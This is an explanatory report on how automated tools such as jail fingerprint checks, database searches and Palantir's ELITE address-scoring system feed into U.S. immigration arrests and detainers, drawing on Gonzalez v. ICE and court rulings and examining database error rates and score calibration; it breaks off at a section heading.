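# Automated tools in immigration enforcement: do their outputs reach arrest and detention decisions?

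## From a record to an arrest and detention: the steps and the decisions

Immigration enforcement in the United States means finding, arresting, detaining and deporting noncitizens who lack or have lost the legal right to be in the country. Two agencies of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) do most of this work. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) works mainly inside the country. Deportation officers in its arrest branch, Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO), look for people, arrest them and keep them in custody. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol, guards the borders and ports of entry, but its agents have the same power to make immigration arrests and have used it in inland cities.

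DHS's January 2026 inventory listed 238 uses of artificial intelligence, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Of these, 86 were for law enforcement, including 49 at CBP and 29 at ICE. ICE's total for all purposes nearly doubled in a year, to 51. The entries include facial recognition, processing tips, analyzing social media and sorting data from seized phones.

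Federal regulations reserve arrests, warrants and custody decisions for designated officers, so the tools on that list can affect those decisions only through their outputs, which are the matches, scores, addresses, summaries, lists or recommendations that users receive. An output's possible effect depends on where it enters the enforcement chain, which runs from a record about a person to a lead, a location, a stop, an arrest and a custody decision.

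### Record, lead and location

A visa application, a border crossing or an earlier deportation case leaves a name, a photograph, fingerprints or an address in a government database. Under section 1357 of title 8 of the U.S. Code, *Powers of immigration officers and employees*, the government fingerprints and photographs everyone aged 14 or over whom it places in removal proceedings, the court process for deportation. Federal, state and local police can get these fingerprints and photographs on request. Officers do not need any particular suspicion under that section to look someone up.

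A record becomes a lead when something suggests that a person or place is worth an officer's attention. At this stage, fingerprint systems check people newly booked into local jails against immigration records. Other software sorts tips from the public, searches social media and commercial data, or ranks people already under agency monitoring by how likely they are to abscond. An officer or analyst then chooses whom to pursue, and section 1357 sets no standard for that choice.

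If the person is already in jail, ICE can send a detainer, a request that the jail hold the person or notify ICE of their release, so that ICE can take custody. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Detainer provisions under section 287(d)(3) of the Act* limits the hold to 48 hours, not counting weekends and holidays. Because nobody has to trace or stop the person, there can be very few steps between a fingerprint match and ICE custody.

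The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards for enforcement activities* sets a threshold for acting on leads about places. It ties site inspections, in which officers go to a workplace or other location to find people who are there unlawfully, to a reasonable suspicion that such people are present. Officers need a warrant or consent to question people in the non-public parts of a business. In the parts open to the public, they may question anyone they believe to be a noncitizen, without any suspicion about that individual.

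For everyone else, officers have to find an address. Skip tracing uses records, online searches and visits to work out where a person now lives or works. Some tools add an address confidence score, which rates from 0 to 100 how likely the person is to live there. License plate readers and phone location data are also used at this step. Officers and their supervisors choose the address and the hour, again without having to meet a legal standard for the choice.

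ICE recently changed its position on when officers may enter a home without consent. An administrative warrant is an immigration arrest warrant signed by an immigration officer rather than a judge, and for years ICE's guidance did not treat one as permission to enter. A May 2025 memo told officers that they may force entry on a removal warrant, Form I-205, if the person has a final order of removal. Under the memo, a wrong address can lead officers to force their way into a stranger's home. Scripps News' *Immigration officers assert sweeping power to enter homes without a judge's warrant* (2026) carried the Associated Press report that disclosed the memo. Two community groups in Boston sued in January 2026, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE authorizes forceful entries to residences based on administrative warrants alone*.

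### Stop and identification

An immigration officer, like anyone else, may question a person who is free to walk away. To hold that person even briefly, the officer needs reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts the officer can state, that the person is in the country unlawfully or is committing a federal offense. A license plate lookup that returns the owner's immigration record can supply such a fact before the officer speaks to anyone.

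Courts have not settled how little evidence can justify a stop. In July 2025 a federal judge in Los Angeles barred stops based only on ethnicity, language or accent, type of work, presence at a particular location, or any combination of these. The Supreme Court suspended her order that September, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's timeline of the litigation. Justice Kavanaugh, writing only for himself, said that apparent ethnicity could not justify a stop alone but could count as a "relevant factor" alongside others. If that view holds, an officer may need little from a database to make a stop lawful, and it becomes harder to argue afterwards that the database was the reason for the stop.

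After stopping someone, officers try to identify them by asking questions and checking documents. They may also take a fingerprint or photograph for a one-to-many search, which compares it with every record in a stored collection, called the gallery. The search returns candidate matches, which are similar records that may belong to someone else. A match gives the officer a name and the immigration status recorded under it, so an error in identification becomes part of the grounds for arrest.

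### Arrest, with and without a warrant

An officer may arrest a person for an immigration violation only with "reason to believe" that the person is in the country unlawfully. The courts and ICE guidance treat that phrase as probable cause, a higher standard than the reasonable suspicion that justifies a stop. The officer must also have a warrant, unless there is probable cause to believe that the person is "likely to escape" before the officer can get one (section 1357(a)(2)).

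The warrant is a modest safeguard. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exercise of power by immigration officers* lists 53 categories of official who may issue one, including supervisory deportation officers and Border Patrol watch commanders. The list ends with a catch-all for others to whom the department delegates the power, and it includes no judges. If the case for a warrant rests on a database match, the person who checks the match is a colleague of the person who found it.

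In January 2026 ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, sent all staff a memo on arrests. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues guidance on arrest warrants and warrantless arrests* (2026) summarizes it as requiring officers to have warrants for all their targets before a targeted operation begins. The requirement applies to targets, but officers also encounter other people during these operations. CBS News calls arrests of these people "collateral arrests" and says they are typically for civil immigration violations and often involve people with no serious criminal record. Software can contribute to a collateral arrest without holding any information about the person arrested. For example, officers might use an address tool to choose a building where they will look for one man, then arrest his neighbor there.

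For such people the whole weight of the law falls on the word "escape". The Lyons memo defined a person as likely to escape if officers would probably not find them at the scene "or another clearly identifiable location" once they had a warrant. It then gave seven factors:

- the person's behavior before and during the encounter
- their means of leaving quickly, such as a car
- their age and health
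- documents that the officer suspects are forged
- information that the officer cannot verify or suspects is false
- probable cause for the crimes of illegal entry or reentry
- failure to register with the government, report an address or carry proof of registration

Judge Beryl Howell ruled in May that this guidance violated an injunction she had issued five months earlier (*Escobar Molina v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). The memo opened with the full definition but then dropped its second half, so officers only had to ask whether the person would stay where they were. The plaintiffs pointed out that anyone waiting for a bus fails that test. The memo also left out community ties. Howell's ruling covers only the District of Columbia, but judges have issued similar injunctions for Colorado and Oregon, and ImmigrationProf Blog's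 *Federal Judge Limits Warrantless Immigration Arrests in Maryland* (2026) reports another, dated December 2, 2026.

An officer learns about several of the seven factors from a screen. A fingerprint or face match may reveal an earlier deportation, a false name or a missing registration, which can bear on the likelihood of escape as well as on unlawful presence. An address tool should make escape seem less likely when it gives ICE a recent address in which it has high confidence, because officers could get a warrant and then look for the person at a clearly identifiable place. There is little sign that officers reason this way. In a Minnesota case in March 2026, Judge Eric Tostrud found no evidence that officers had tried to determine whether the people they arrested would be at some other suitable location. He still declined to issue an injunction, chiefly because the plaintiffs could not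 show that they faced arrest again.

### Booking and custody

Booking is the first point at which someone other than the arresting officer is supposed to review the case. After an arrest without a warrant, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disposition of cases of aliens arrested without warrant* calls for a different officer to examine the person, unless no other qualified officer is readily available. That officer can send the case on with only prima facie evidence of a violation, which is enough to support the charge if nothing contradicts it. Staff also take fingerprints, which can confirm or correct an identification made in the street. Within 48 hours of the arrest, except in an emergency, officials must decide whether to keep the person in custody and whether to issue a charging document and a warrant.

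The custody determination is the decision to detain a person, set a bond or release them while their case proceeds. It has two regimes. The first, discretionary detention, rests on section 1226(a) of title 8 and lets officials who can issue warrants also release people. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Apprehension, custody, and detention* requires a person seeking release to satisfy the officer that they pose no danger and will probably appear at future hearings. An immigration judge, who works for the Justice Department, can review the officer's decision. In these discretionary cases, risk assessment software recommends detention or release.

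Mandatory detention removes the choice between detaining and releasing someone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mandatory Detention During Removal Proceedings* (2026), it covers people with certain criminal histories and at least some of those who seek admission to the country. The U.S. Congress' *Laken Riley Act* expanded it in 2025 to include people charged with theft, and the government now applies it to nearly everyone who entered without inspection, a reading that the Supreme Court has agreed to review. Where the law forbids release on bond, software's recommendation to release someone can have almost no effect, however carefully an officer reads it.

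### Available, consulted, relied on, decisive

People who write about these systems often say that a tool "was used" in an arrest. The phrase can mean at least four things, which a hypothetical case can help distinguish.

An ERO officer is looking for a man who overstayed his visa. His file contains one address, an apartment on Alder Street that he gave four years ago. The officer has a login for her unit's address tool, so its output is *available* to her. On the morning of the operation, she *consults* the output by opening the man's entry, which lists a house on Pine Street with a score of 87. She *relies on* the output, or gives it weight, by taking her team to Pine Street because of the score. He is there, and she arrests him. Without the tool, she would have gone to Alder Street, found that he had moved out, and returned to the office. The output was *decisive* because she would have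 decided differently without it.

The output would not have been decisive if a caller had told ICE a week earlier that the man was living on Pine Street, and the officer had already planned to go there. She might still have found the score reassuring and given it some weight, but she would have knocked on the same door without it. An observer would have seen her do the same things that morning in either case.

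Each level applies to a particular decision and a particular person. The score determined where the team went. It had no bearing on whether the man had overstayed, which his visa record showed, or on whether ICE should detain him afterwards. If an analyst had run the search and given the officer the Pine Street address on paper, without the score, the officer would have relied on the output of a system she never opened and perhaps did not know about. If asked under oath, she would honestly deny using it.

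### What each kind of document can prove

| Document | Highest level it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or official inventory | Available | Whether the tool reached this office or this officer |
| Manual or training slides | Available | Whether officers do what the manual tells them |
| Search log | Consulted | What the officer made of the result |
| Arrest report | Relied on | Whatever the officer left out |
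| Sworn testimony | Relied on, sometimes decisive | Whether the witness remembers correctly and is candid |
| Outcome data | Decisive, across a group of cases | Which individual cases the tool changed |

A contract shows at most that a tool was available, and it may not show even that, because agencies buy licenses that some field offices never receive. Inventories can also omit tools that are in use. Nextgov/FCW reports that DHS's inspector general found 66 uses, including ICE's facial recognition, that the department had at first left out of its mandatory reporting. DHS labels 35 of its law enforcement uses "high-impact", which under federal policy means that the output is a principal basis for consequential decisions. The label is evidence of how the agency expects people to use a system, but it doesn't show that the system was used in any particular arrest.

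Search logs are useful evidence because their timestamps show whether a search came before an arrest. A search at 5:40 could have influenced an arrest at 6:30. One at 7:15 came too late for that, though it might have affected what the officer wrote in the report.

The standard arrest report is Form I-213, and an officer would record reliance on a tool in its narrative section. If the narrative doesn't mention a tool, that is only weak evidence that none was used. Officers complete the form after the arrest, and ICE lets them amend it later if they mark the change. Even under Howell's injunction, which required specific details on escape risk, ICE's own check of eleven warrantless arrests in the Washington area in January 2026 found three reports with no analysis of that risk. CBP responded to the same injunction by adding four fields to its arrest report, for the grounds of the suspected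 violation, the type of location, the person's community ties and the facts supporting likely escape. An agent could fill in all four without mentioning that they had used a face-matching app to identify the person.

Testimony can reveal more because a lawyer can ask the officer which systems she opened, why she believed the result, and what she would have done without it. Her answer to the last question is a guess, and she has an interest in how the arrest looks. Even so, that answer is usually the only direct evidence of whether an output was decisive in a single case.

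Outcome data can address the same question for many cases at once, for example by comparing detention rates before and after a software change, provided that little else changed at the same time. But this works only if the agency also records its failures. The regulation that requires immigration officers to record the results of every site inspection, including those where they find nobody unlawfully present, does not require them to record database searches that return the wrong person.

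## Fingerprint matches and jail detainers: Gonzalez v. ICE

Fingerprint checks in local jails are the longest-running automated route into immigration custody. Under Secure Communities, which ICE launched in 2008, fingerprints that police send to the FBI after an arrest also go to DHS, whatever the charge. The government ended the program in November 2014 and brought it back in February 2017. Graber (2025) estimates in *Gonzalez v. ICE Litigation Against ICE Detainers* that detainers facilitate 70% of ICE arrests.

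Gonzalez v. ICE, a class action that began in Los Angeles in 2013, produced sworn testimony about how fingerprint matches lead to jail detainers. The case ended in a settlement that restricts some of ICE's detainers until March 2030.

### From booking to detainer

Before 2008, ICE agents stationed in prisons and some jails identified deportable people by interviewing them and reading their records. Secure Communities replaced much of that work with an automatic search. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2019) set out the steps as they stood at trial:

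1. The jail sends a person's fingerprints to the FBI. Software compares them with the FBI's own records and with IDENT, the DHS fingerprint database.
2. If IDENT holds a match, the system automatically sends a query to an ICE support center.
3. A program called ACRIMe searches ten databases for other records tied to the same fingerprints. It compiles a response containing the person's basic details, criminal history and a short statement about immigration status.
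4. An analyst employed by a contractor reads the response and recommends either a detainer or no action.
5. An ICE deportation officer makes the decision and, if it is yes, sends the jail a detainer with an administrative warrant.

The last two steps often take place at the Pacific Enforcement Response Center in Laguna Niguel, California. At the time of the trial, it handled the Los Angeles region around the clock, and 42 states and two territories after hours. Its staff issued detainers without interviewing anyone or investigating beyond the databases. Analysts could run extra searches in complex cases, but there was no evidence of how often they did.

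The statement about immigration status could be tentative. One response in the trial record stated that a visitor "may be in violation of immigration laws" if the person had stayed past the permitted date without permission, and ended with the description of the visitor as an apparent overstay.

ICE issued many more detainers after automation. It issued roughly 600 a month in fiscal year 2005 and more than 26,000 a month by the end of fiscal year 2011, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Gerardo Gonzalez v. ICE* (2020). Automation probably explains much of the rise, but the threshold for issuing a detainer was also very low. Until December 2012, ICE could issue one as soon as it had opened an investigation into whether someone was deportable.

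Many detainers never led to an ICE arrest. The government estimated that the Pacific center issued nearly 50,000 detainers in fiscal year 2019, and trial evidence indicated that ICE did not take custody of up to 80% of the people named in its detainers. Some states forbid their jails to comply, but ICE still sends detainers to those jails.

ICE could also issue a detainer when the immigration databases held no record of a person. If another database listed a foreign birthplace for that person, an agent could infer that the person had entered the country unlawfully. An ICE agent inferred this about Gerardo Gonzalez.

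### The citizen who could not post bail

Gonzalez is a U.S. citizen born in the Pacoima district of Los Angeles. When the Los Angeles police arrested him in December 2012, an officer wrote on his booking record that he was born in Mexico. A county criminal history database repeated the error. An ICE agent ran Gonzalez's name, saw the Mexican birthplace, and found no record in two other databases that he had entered the country legally or was lawfully present. Because he was born in the U.S., he would have had no entry to record. The agent issued a detainer on December 31 without anyone from ICE speaking to Gonzalez first.

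The detainer made no difference until the following May, when Gonzalez became eligible for release on $95,000 bail. His girlfriend went to a bondsman, who told her about the detainer. The Los Angeles sheriff honored every ICE detainer, so even if Gonzalez had posted bail, the jail would have held him for up to five more days for ICE to collect him. He sued on June 19, 2013, and ICE canceled the detainer within hours. A second plaintiff, Simon Chinivizyan, was a U.S. citizen from Uzbekistan. When he filed suit, the county was still holding him only because of an ICE detainer.

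The government later agreed in court that the agent had issued Gonzalez's detainer because of the false birthplace and the missing records. This is unusually direct evidence that a database output was decisive, since the agent would have had no grounds for the detainer without those search results.

### Identity and immigration status

The district court found IDENT, which held more than 237 million identities, to be "a very accurate source of biometric matching". The system could link a person's records even when officers had misspelled the name. The plaintiffs did not need to show that fingerprint matching was inaccurate.

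But a match only establishes that the person in jail is someone whose fingerprints DHS already has. IDENT includes U.S. citizens who enrolled in trusted traveler programs or gave their fingerprints when they applied to naturalize. Whether someone is a citizen, a lawful resident or deportable is a legal question about that person's history, and the answer can change without a new set of fingerprints.

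In one case from the trial record, ICE issued a detainer for a U.S. citizen because its databases still listed him as a lawful permanent resident. He was 16 when his father became a citizen in October 2000, and he became a citizen automatically when the Child Citizenship Act took effect the following February. ICE issued the detainer years later and lifted it after two weeks, when a second reviewer read his file and worked out that he was a citizen. The reviewer also noted that deportation proceedings against him had ended in 2013 because of his claim to citizenship. The error was in the record attached to his fingerprints, so a perfect fingerprint match would not have prevented the detainer.

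No database lists everyone born in the United States, and none lists people who became citizens through their parents. The court also heard evidence of errors in the databases that ICE did search:

| Database | Purpose | Evidence of error |
|---|---|---|
| Central Index System | Locating a person's immigration file | The field for immigration category was wrong for 12% of people in a 2012 DHS study |
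| CLAIMS 3 | Tracking applications for immigration benefits | People familiar with it put the error rate close to 30%, and it deletes records after 15 years |
| Arrival and Departure Information System | Generating leads on visa overstays | DHS's inspector general found in 2017 that it wrongly identified overstays more than 42% of the time |

The overstay figure is mostly made up of people who had applied for or received permission to stay longer (about 25% of those flagged) and people who had left the country on time (17%). CBP's policy was to corroborate this system's alerts before acting against anyone, but ICE relied on the system without corroboration.

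In 2012 a senior ICE official, David Marin, told headquarters that his office was seeing more citizens whom database checks had marked as deportable. He wrote that such cases "occur frequently" and that it was hard to get the agency responsible for the Central Index System to correct an entry.

None of these percentages is the error rate for detainers, because the studies covered different groups of people and an officer who checks several databases may find in one a fact missing from another. ICE's own data come closest to an overall figure. Of 12,797 detainers issued between May 2015 and February 2016, ICE lifted 771, or 6%, because the person was a citizen or otherwise not deportable. ICE expressly recorded citizenship as the reason in 42 of those cases.

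That 6% could be too low, since it counts only the mistakes that ICE discovered, and ICE had little reason to recheck the file of someone it never came for. But the figure predates December 2017, when the center went from searching five databases to ten, so later detainers may have been more accurate.

### What the courts decided

In his first major ruling on detainers, in February 2018, Judge André Birotte held that a foreign birthplace and the lack of a match in federal immigration databases do not together establish probable cause under the Fourth Amendment. He also held that ICE could not issue detainers without a warrant or an assessment that the person was likely to escape. That November, ICE canceled all its active detainers that lacked a warrant, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Gonzalez v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement*.

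After a seven-day trial in 2019, Birotte ruled that the databases ICE used could not justify a detainer on their own. He found that they held outdated information about facts that change, lacked essential records, and were not designed to establish that a person was deportable. He issued an injunction barring the Pacific center and other ICE offices in the Central District of California from issuing detainers based on database searches alone. A second injunction barred them from sending detainers to states whose laws did not authorize local police to make civil immigration arrests.

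In September 2020 the Ninth Circuit threw out both injunctions. On the databases, the majority identified three errors in Birotte's reasoning:

- He had named sixteen databases but assessed the reliability of only six.
- He had treated a database as unreliable because of its original purpose. The majority said that purpose alone does not decide reliability, although an explicit warning against using a database for arrests would count.
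- He had listed faults in individual databases without asking how often the whole system produced detainers for people who were not deportable. He had cited the 771 lifted detainers but had drawn no finding about error rates from them.

The appeals court sent the question of whether the databases were reliable back for more fact-finding. It did not find them reliable, and it said that Birotte might "ultimately be proven correct". The case settled before he ruled again, so his 2019 conclusion has no legal force.

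The majority overturned the second injunction, holding that whether a detainer violates the Fourth Amendment depends on probable cause, regardless of state limits on police powers.

The Ninth Circuit sided with the plaintiffs on other points. It upheld the certification of the class, with Gonzalez as its representative, even though ICE had canceled his detainer. It also revived a claim that Judge Beverly Reid O'Connell, Birotte's predecessor on the case, had rejected. It held that the Fourth Amendment requires a neutral person to review probable cause promptly when a detainer keeps someone in custody. The reviewer does not have to be a federal judge and could be an immigration judge. Judge Bridget Bade dissented, arguing that Congress had barred lower courts from issuing class-wide injunctions of this kind.

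### The settlement and its missing reviewers

The parties negotiated for about three years, and the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2024) took effect on March 4, 2025. It covers detainers based on fingerprints and database checks, as well as those based on a person's own statements or other evidence. It applies to ICE offices in the Central District and to the Pacific center's work for other parts of the country, and it still applies if ICE moves that work elsewhere. It does not cover people with a final removal order or a deportation case already under way, or detainers that other field offices issue during their own working hours.

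Before issuing a covered detainer, an officer must check eleven named databases or systems. If there are signs that the person was born in California before 1996, the officer must also check the state's birth index. That check might have cleared Gonzalez if somebody had doubted the Mexican birthplace on his booking record.

ICE must also interview the person or read the full immigration file in some cases, including when there is no fingerprint match in IDENT, conflicting information about citizenship, or a record of U.S. military service. The same applies to someone who became a permanent resident as a child, unless the officer can confirm who both parents are and that neither naturalized before the child turned 18. ICE must also do an interview or file review if it has access to the jail and the jail is within 30 miles of an ICE office, or if the jail will arrange a call.

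The officer then writes a statement of probable cause, listing the databases checked and their results. A reviewer at DHS headquarters, independent of ICE, receives the statement and all the search results, including those the officer did not rely on. The reviewer generally has 48 hours to agree or disagree. If the reviewer disagrees or the deadline passes, ICE must tell the jail within three hours not to rely on the detainer, and then cancel it. The homeland security secretary can overrule a reviewer who disagrees.

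ICE does not have to create this review if it stops issuing the covered detainers. As of May 2025, ICE had not created the review, according to the Immigrant Legal Resource Center (2025), so it could not issue those detainers against class members. The National Immigrant Justice Center, which represents the class, says the affected offices can only send a form asking the jail for advance notice of a release.

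With that form, ICE can still have officers waiting when the person is released, but the jail has no authority to hold anyone for them. Graber notes that the request does not rest on probable cause. The fingerprint search still runs and can still bring ICE officers to the jail, without the neutral review that the settlement was meant to provide.

### Tracing a detainer back to a search

A detainer is easier to connect to an automated search than most arrests are, because an officer writes the detainer from the search results and marks its basis on the form. The third of the form's four boxes indicates a fingerprint identification and a check of federal databases. If an officer at the Pacific center marked only that box, the search was almost certainly decisive, since staff there did no other investigation. The search may still have had no effect on custody if the jail ignored the detainer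 or ICE never picked the person up.

The form does not identify the record the officer relied on. In Gonzalez's case, the lawsuit revealed it. Tracing an error to its origin can be even harder. The digital rights group EFF (2020) argued in a brief to the Ninth Circuit that ICE used such a "labyrinth of systems" that nobody could track how data moved between them.

The settlement's statement of probable cause would fill part of this gap by listing each database and its results, but ICE doesn't have to write one when it only asks for notice of a release. Every six months, ICE must also give the plaintiffs' lawyers a spreadsheet of the database responses that the Pacific center received about people arrested outside the Central District. The spreadsheet includes the time of each response, the person's immigration status, and what the center and the field office did with the case, but it does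 not have to include the database entries behind the officer's decision.

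## ELITE: scoring addresses and mapping people to arrest

Jail detainers apply only to people the police have already arrested. To arrest anyone else, ICE usually has to find out where the person lives. Since June 2025, its deportation officers have had a tool for this called ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement. Palantir, a data analytics company, built ELITE and has worked with ICE since the Obama administration.

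Much of what is publicly known about ELITE comes from a leaked user guide. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* first described the guide in January 2026, along with sworn testimony from an officer who used the tool. The outlet released a retyped version two weeks later with *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

### From a rap sheet to a pin on a map

ELITE collects addresses from many databases. Some addresses are in labeled fields, and others are in the text of warrants and rap sheets (records of a person's arrests and convictions). Commercial large language models extract the addresses from these documents, and ELITE converts them to a standard format. According to DHS's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, ICE uses language models in ELITE only for this extraction.

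Each person in ELITE has a dossier with a name, photograph, date of birth, full address and Alien Number, the government's identifier for an immigrant. Next to the address, the officer sees an address confidence score from 0 to 100 and the agency or company that supplied the address. 404 Media found two example scores in the guide, 98.95 and 77.25.

Officers can look people up by name, date of birth or Alien Number, up to 50 at a time, or start from a map if they have no names. The map, on a screen called the Geospatial Lead Sourcing Tab, shows people at their addresses. Officers can filter them under headings such as "Location" and "Criminality", then pick people one by one or draw a shape on the map to see everyone inside it. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project notes that the guide also describes a heat map and a way to export target lists. Supervisors approve the selections before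 officers go out.

The guide has separate instructions for "Special Operations", which are groups of people ICE's leadership has chosen in advance. EFF reports that users are supposed to turn off filters for these operations so that the map will "display all targets". An officer who does this would see everyone in the group, including people a criminal-history filter would have hidden.

ELITE is easy to confuse with ImmigrationOS, a larger Palantir project. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, which is meant to help select and apprehend people for deportation, track those who leave on their own, and manage the logistics of removal. *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump's Abusive Removal Campaign* (Feng and Stanley, 2026) reports that ImmigrationOS extends a case management system Palantir has run for ICE since 2014. A $29.9 million addendum that began in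 September 2025 pays for further work on ELITE and some other tools. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, could not establish from public documents whether ICE bought ELITE as part of ImmigrationOS or separately, so a contract description of ImmigrationOS is weak evidence of what ELITE can do.

### Where the addresses come from

404 Media found three outside sources named in the guide: the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, and "CLEAR", which is probably Thomson Reuters' commercial database of that name. DHS also lists ICE's own Enforcement Integrated Database as a source. There may be others, since the guide describes ELITE as "integrating new data sources".

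HHS oversees Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. People have good reason to give their insurer a current address, so Medicaid records are useful for finding them. A 2025 agreement would let ICE receive personal data on nearly 80 million Medicaid patients, according to *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026). According to several accounts, ELITE uses Medicaid data. But 404 Media's description of the guide mentions only HHS, which runs many programs, and Palantir has acknowledged only that there may be "limited information sharing" between parts of HHS and ICE.

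More than 20 states sued over the Medicaid agreement. In December 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria allowed health officials to give ICE home addresses and some other details about immigrants without lawful status in those states. The officials soon sent more than he had allowed. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* describes one January 2026 file on refugees in Minnesota that included U.S. citizens, and another covering millions of people, many of them in the country legally. Chhabria paused the sharing in late May.

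ICE was supposed to delete the larger file. In July health officials accidentally sent it again, and a search then found that half a dozen ICE users still had the January copy. Court filings also revealed that ICE had given the data to Palantir, which said it had deleted the file on the government's instructions. The filings that NPR describes do not show that the file entered ELITE, although it is reasonable to ask, since Palantir had the file.

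KFF, a health policy research group that Bove quotes, doubts that officials can identify unlawfully present immigrants in Medicaid records if those records resemble the ones researchers use. The scope of the order was still unsettled in September, when Chhabria told the states and the government to agree on it. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he was unsure how the order should apply to people with Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, a program that defers deportation for some people brought to the country as children.

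Other HHS data have less protection. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that a federal judge in New York refused to stop HHS from sharing aid recipients' information with DHS and other agencies, because the nonprofits that sued had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm.

The government has fared worse in court over tax records. In July 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began processing ICE's requests for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people. The law requires ICE to supply an address for each taxpayer before the IRS can disclose one. The IRS instead accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real ZIP code (Raymond 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The IRS had released 47,289 records before a judge blocked the policy.

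A federal appeals court upheld that block on September 8, 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that the procedure automated the review of millions of records "without any individual review". The injunction is preliminary, and according to Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*, the court found that the arrangement likely violates the law. The IRS is not among the sources that 404 Media found in the guide, so it is unclear whether any of the released addresses reached ELITE.

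Officials have also prepared to add data that mostly concern citizens. *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show* (Knutson, 2026) reports that ICE's investigative arm, in a July 2026 internal report, described voter data from six states as "pending Palantir entry" into ELITE. The investigators were looking for noncitizens who had voted illegally. Knutson also cites court filings alleging that ICE has stored dossiers in ELITE on people who observe its operations.

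It is unclear who appears on ELITE's map. In a March 2026 letter to EFF, Palantir (2026) said the tool locates "known foreign nationals who meet criteria for removal". Feng and Stanley write that, according to ICE agents' testimony, the app counted people with an "immigration nexus", meaning any past dealings with an immigration agency, and that this group could include naturalized citizens. But in 404 Media's account of the testimony, an officer used that phrase about license plate lookups, so it may not describe the people on ELITE's map.

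### What a score of 80 means

404 Media reports that the address confidence score depends on where the address came from and how recent it is. ICE has not published the formula, so outsiders do not know how much weight each source gets, whether anything else counts, or whether someone chose the weights by judgment or derived them from past results. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues list accuracy among the basic facts missing from the public record.

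If source and date are the only inputs, the score doesn't account for how likely a person is to have moved. A retiree who has owned the same house for thirty years and a farmworker who moves every season would get the same score if they gave their addresses to the same agency on the same day. Errors in extraction could also go unnoticed. A recent warrant might contain the addresses of a suspect, a relative and a victim, and if a language model picked out the wrong one, that address could still score well because it came from a recent official document.

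The natural test for such a score is calibration, which means that addresses are correct about as often as their scores predict. Of 1,000 addresses that score 80, about 800 should be correct. If only 500 are, scores at that level are too high. The decimals in a score like 98.95 are not evidence of calibration, because a formula can produce decimals from guessed weights.

An uncalibrated score can still be useful. Suppose that addresses scoring 90 are correct half the time, and those scoring 60 are correct a fifth of the time. Both scores are far too high, but an officer with two addresses for the same man should still try the one that scores 90 first. A tool can also be perfectly calibrated without helping the officer choose, for example if it gives every address a 60 and 60% of the addresses in the database are current.

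Calibration matters more when officers treat the score as a probability. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* argues that a score alone could not justify a judicial warrant to enter a home, and that this helps explain why ELITE suits operations in which officers wait outside. Under the May 2025 memo on forced entry, however, officers may also break into a home to arrest someone with a final removal order. If the scores are poorly calibrated, a score of 80 could mean that ICE has the wrong house half the time rather than one time in five, which would put more residents at risk of a mistaken forced entry.

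To check calibration, ICE would have to record what officers found at each address and compare the results with the scores. Several things would complicate this:

- Officers mostly visit addresses with high scores, so they learn little about the low ones.
- When nobody answers the door, the address may still be correct.
- It is not clear exactly what the score predicts. The guide treats it as confidence in a person's current address, but the officer who testified described it as the likelihood of people "actually being there". Someone can live at an address and be at work when officers arrive.

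Contractors whom ICE pays to verify addresses could supply some of the missing results. Palantir says its software logs every interaction, so the logs should show who opened a dossier and when, but they would not show who lived at the address.

### Twenty pins on one building

The map lets officers compare places as well as people, and the two comparisons can lead to different choices. Suppose an officer is choosing between an apartment building with 200 residents, where ELITE has pinned 20 people with scores of 30 each, and a house with four residents, one of whom is pinned with a score of 80. Assume that the scores are calibrated.

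| | Apartment building | House |
|---|---|---|
| People pinned there | 20 | 1 |
| Chance that each one lives there | 30% | 80% |
| Expected number who live there | 6 | 0.8 |
| Chance that at least one lives there | 99.9% | 80% |
| Total residents | 200 | 4 |
| Chance that a random resident is one of the people pinned | 3% | 20% |

If each of the 20 people pinned to the building has a 0.3 chance of living there, the expected number who do is 20 × 0.3 = 6. The chance that none of them lives there is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, so the chance that at least one does is about 99.9%.

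An officer who wants to make as many arrests as possible should choose the building, even though each of the 20 addresses there is more likely to be wrong than right. If officers wait by the entrance, on average only 3 of every 100 residents who walk out will be people ELITE placed there. Officers can infer almost nothing about any particular person at the door from the density of pins, so they would need something more to single someone out, such as recognizing a face from a dossier photograph. Any arrests of residents ELITE had not placed there would be collateral arrests.

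The 99.9% figure assumes that one address being wrong doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong. But if all 20 came from an old list of tenants, they could all be out of date. In the extreme case, where either all 20 addresses are right or all are wrong, the expected number of people found is still six, but the chance of finding at least one falls to 30%.

The building would remain the better choice even if its scores were badly inflated. If each person had only a 10% chance of living there, officers could still expect to find two of them and, again assuming the chances are independent, would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. They could make arrests there and conclude that ELITE works well, even though 90% of its addresses in the building were wrong. Successful operations in dense areas are therefore poor evidence that the scores are accurate.

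### DHS's description and the officer's testimony

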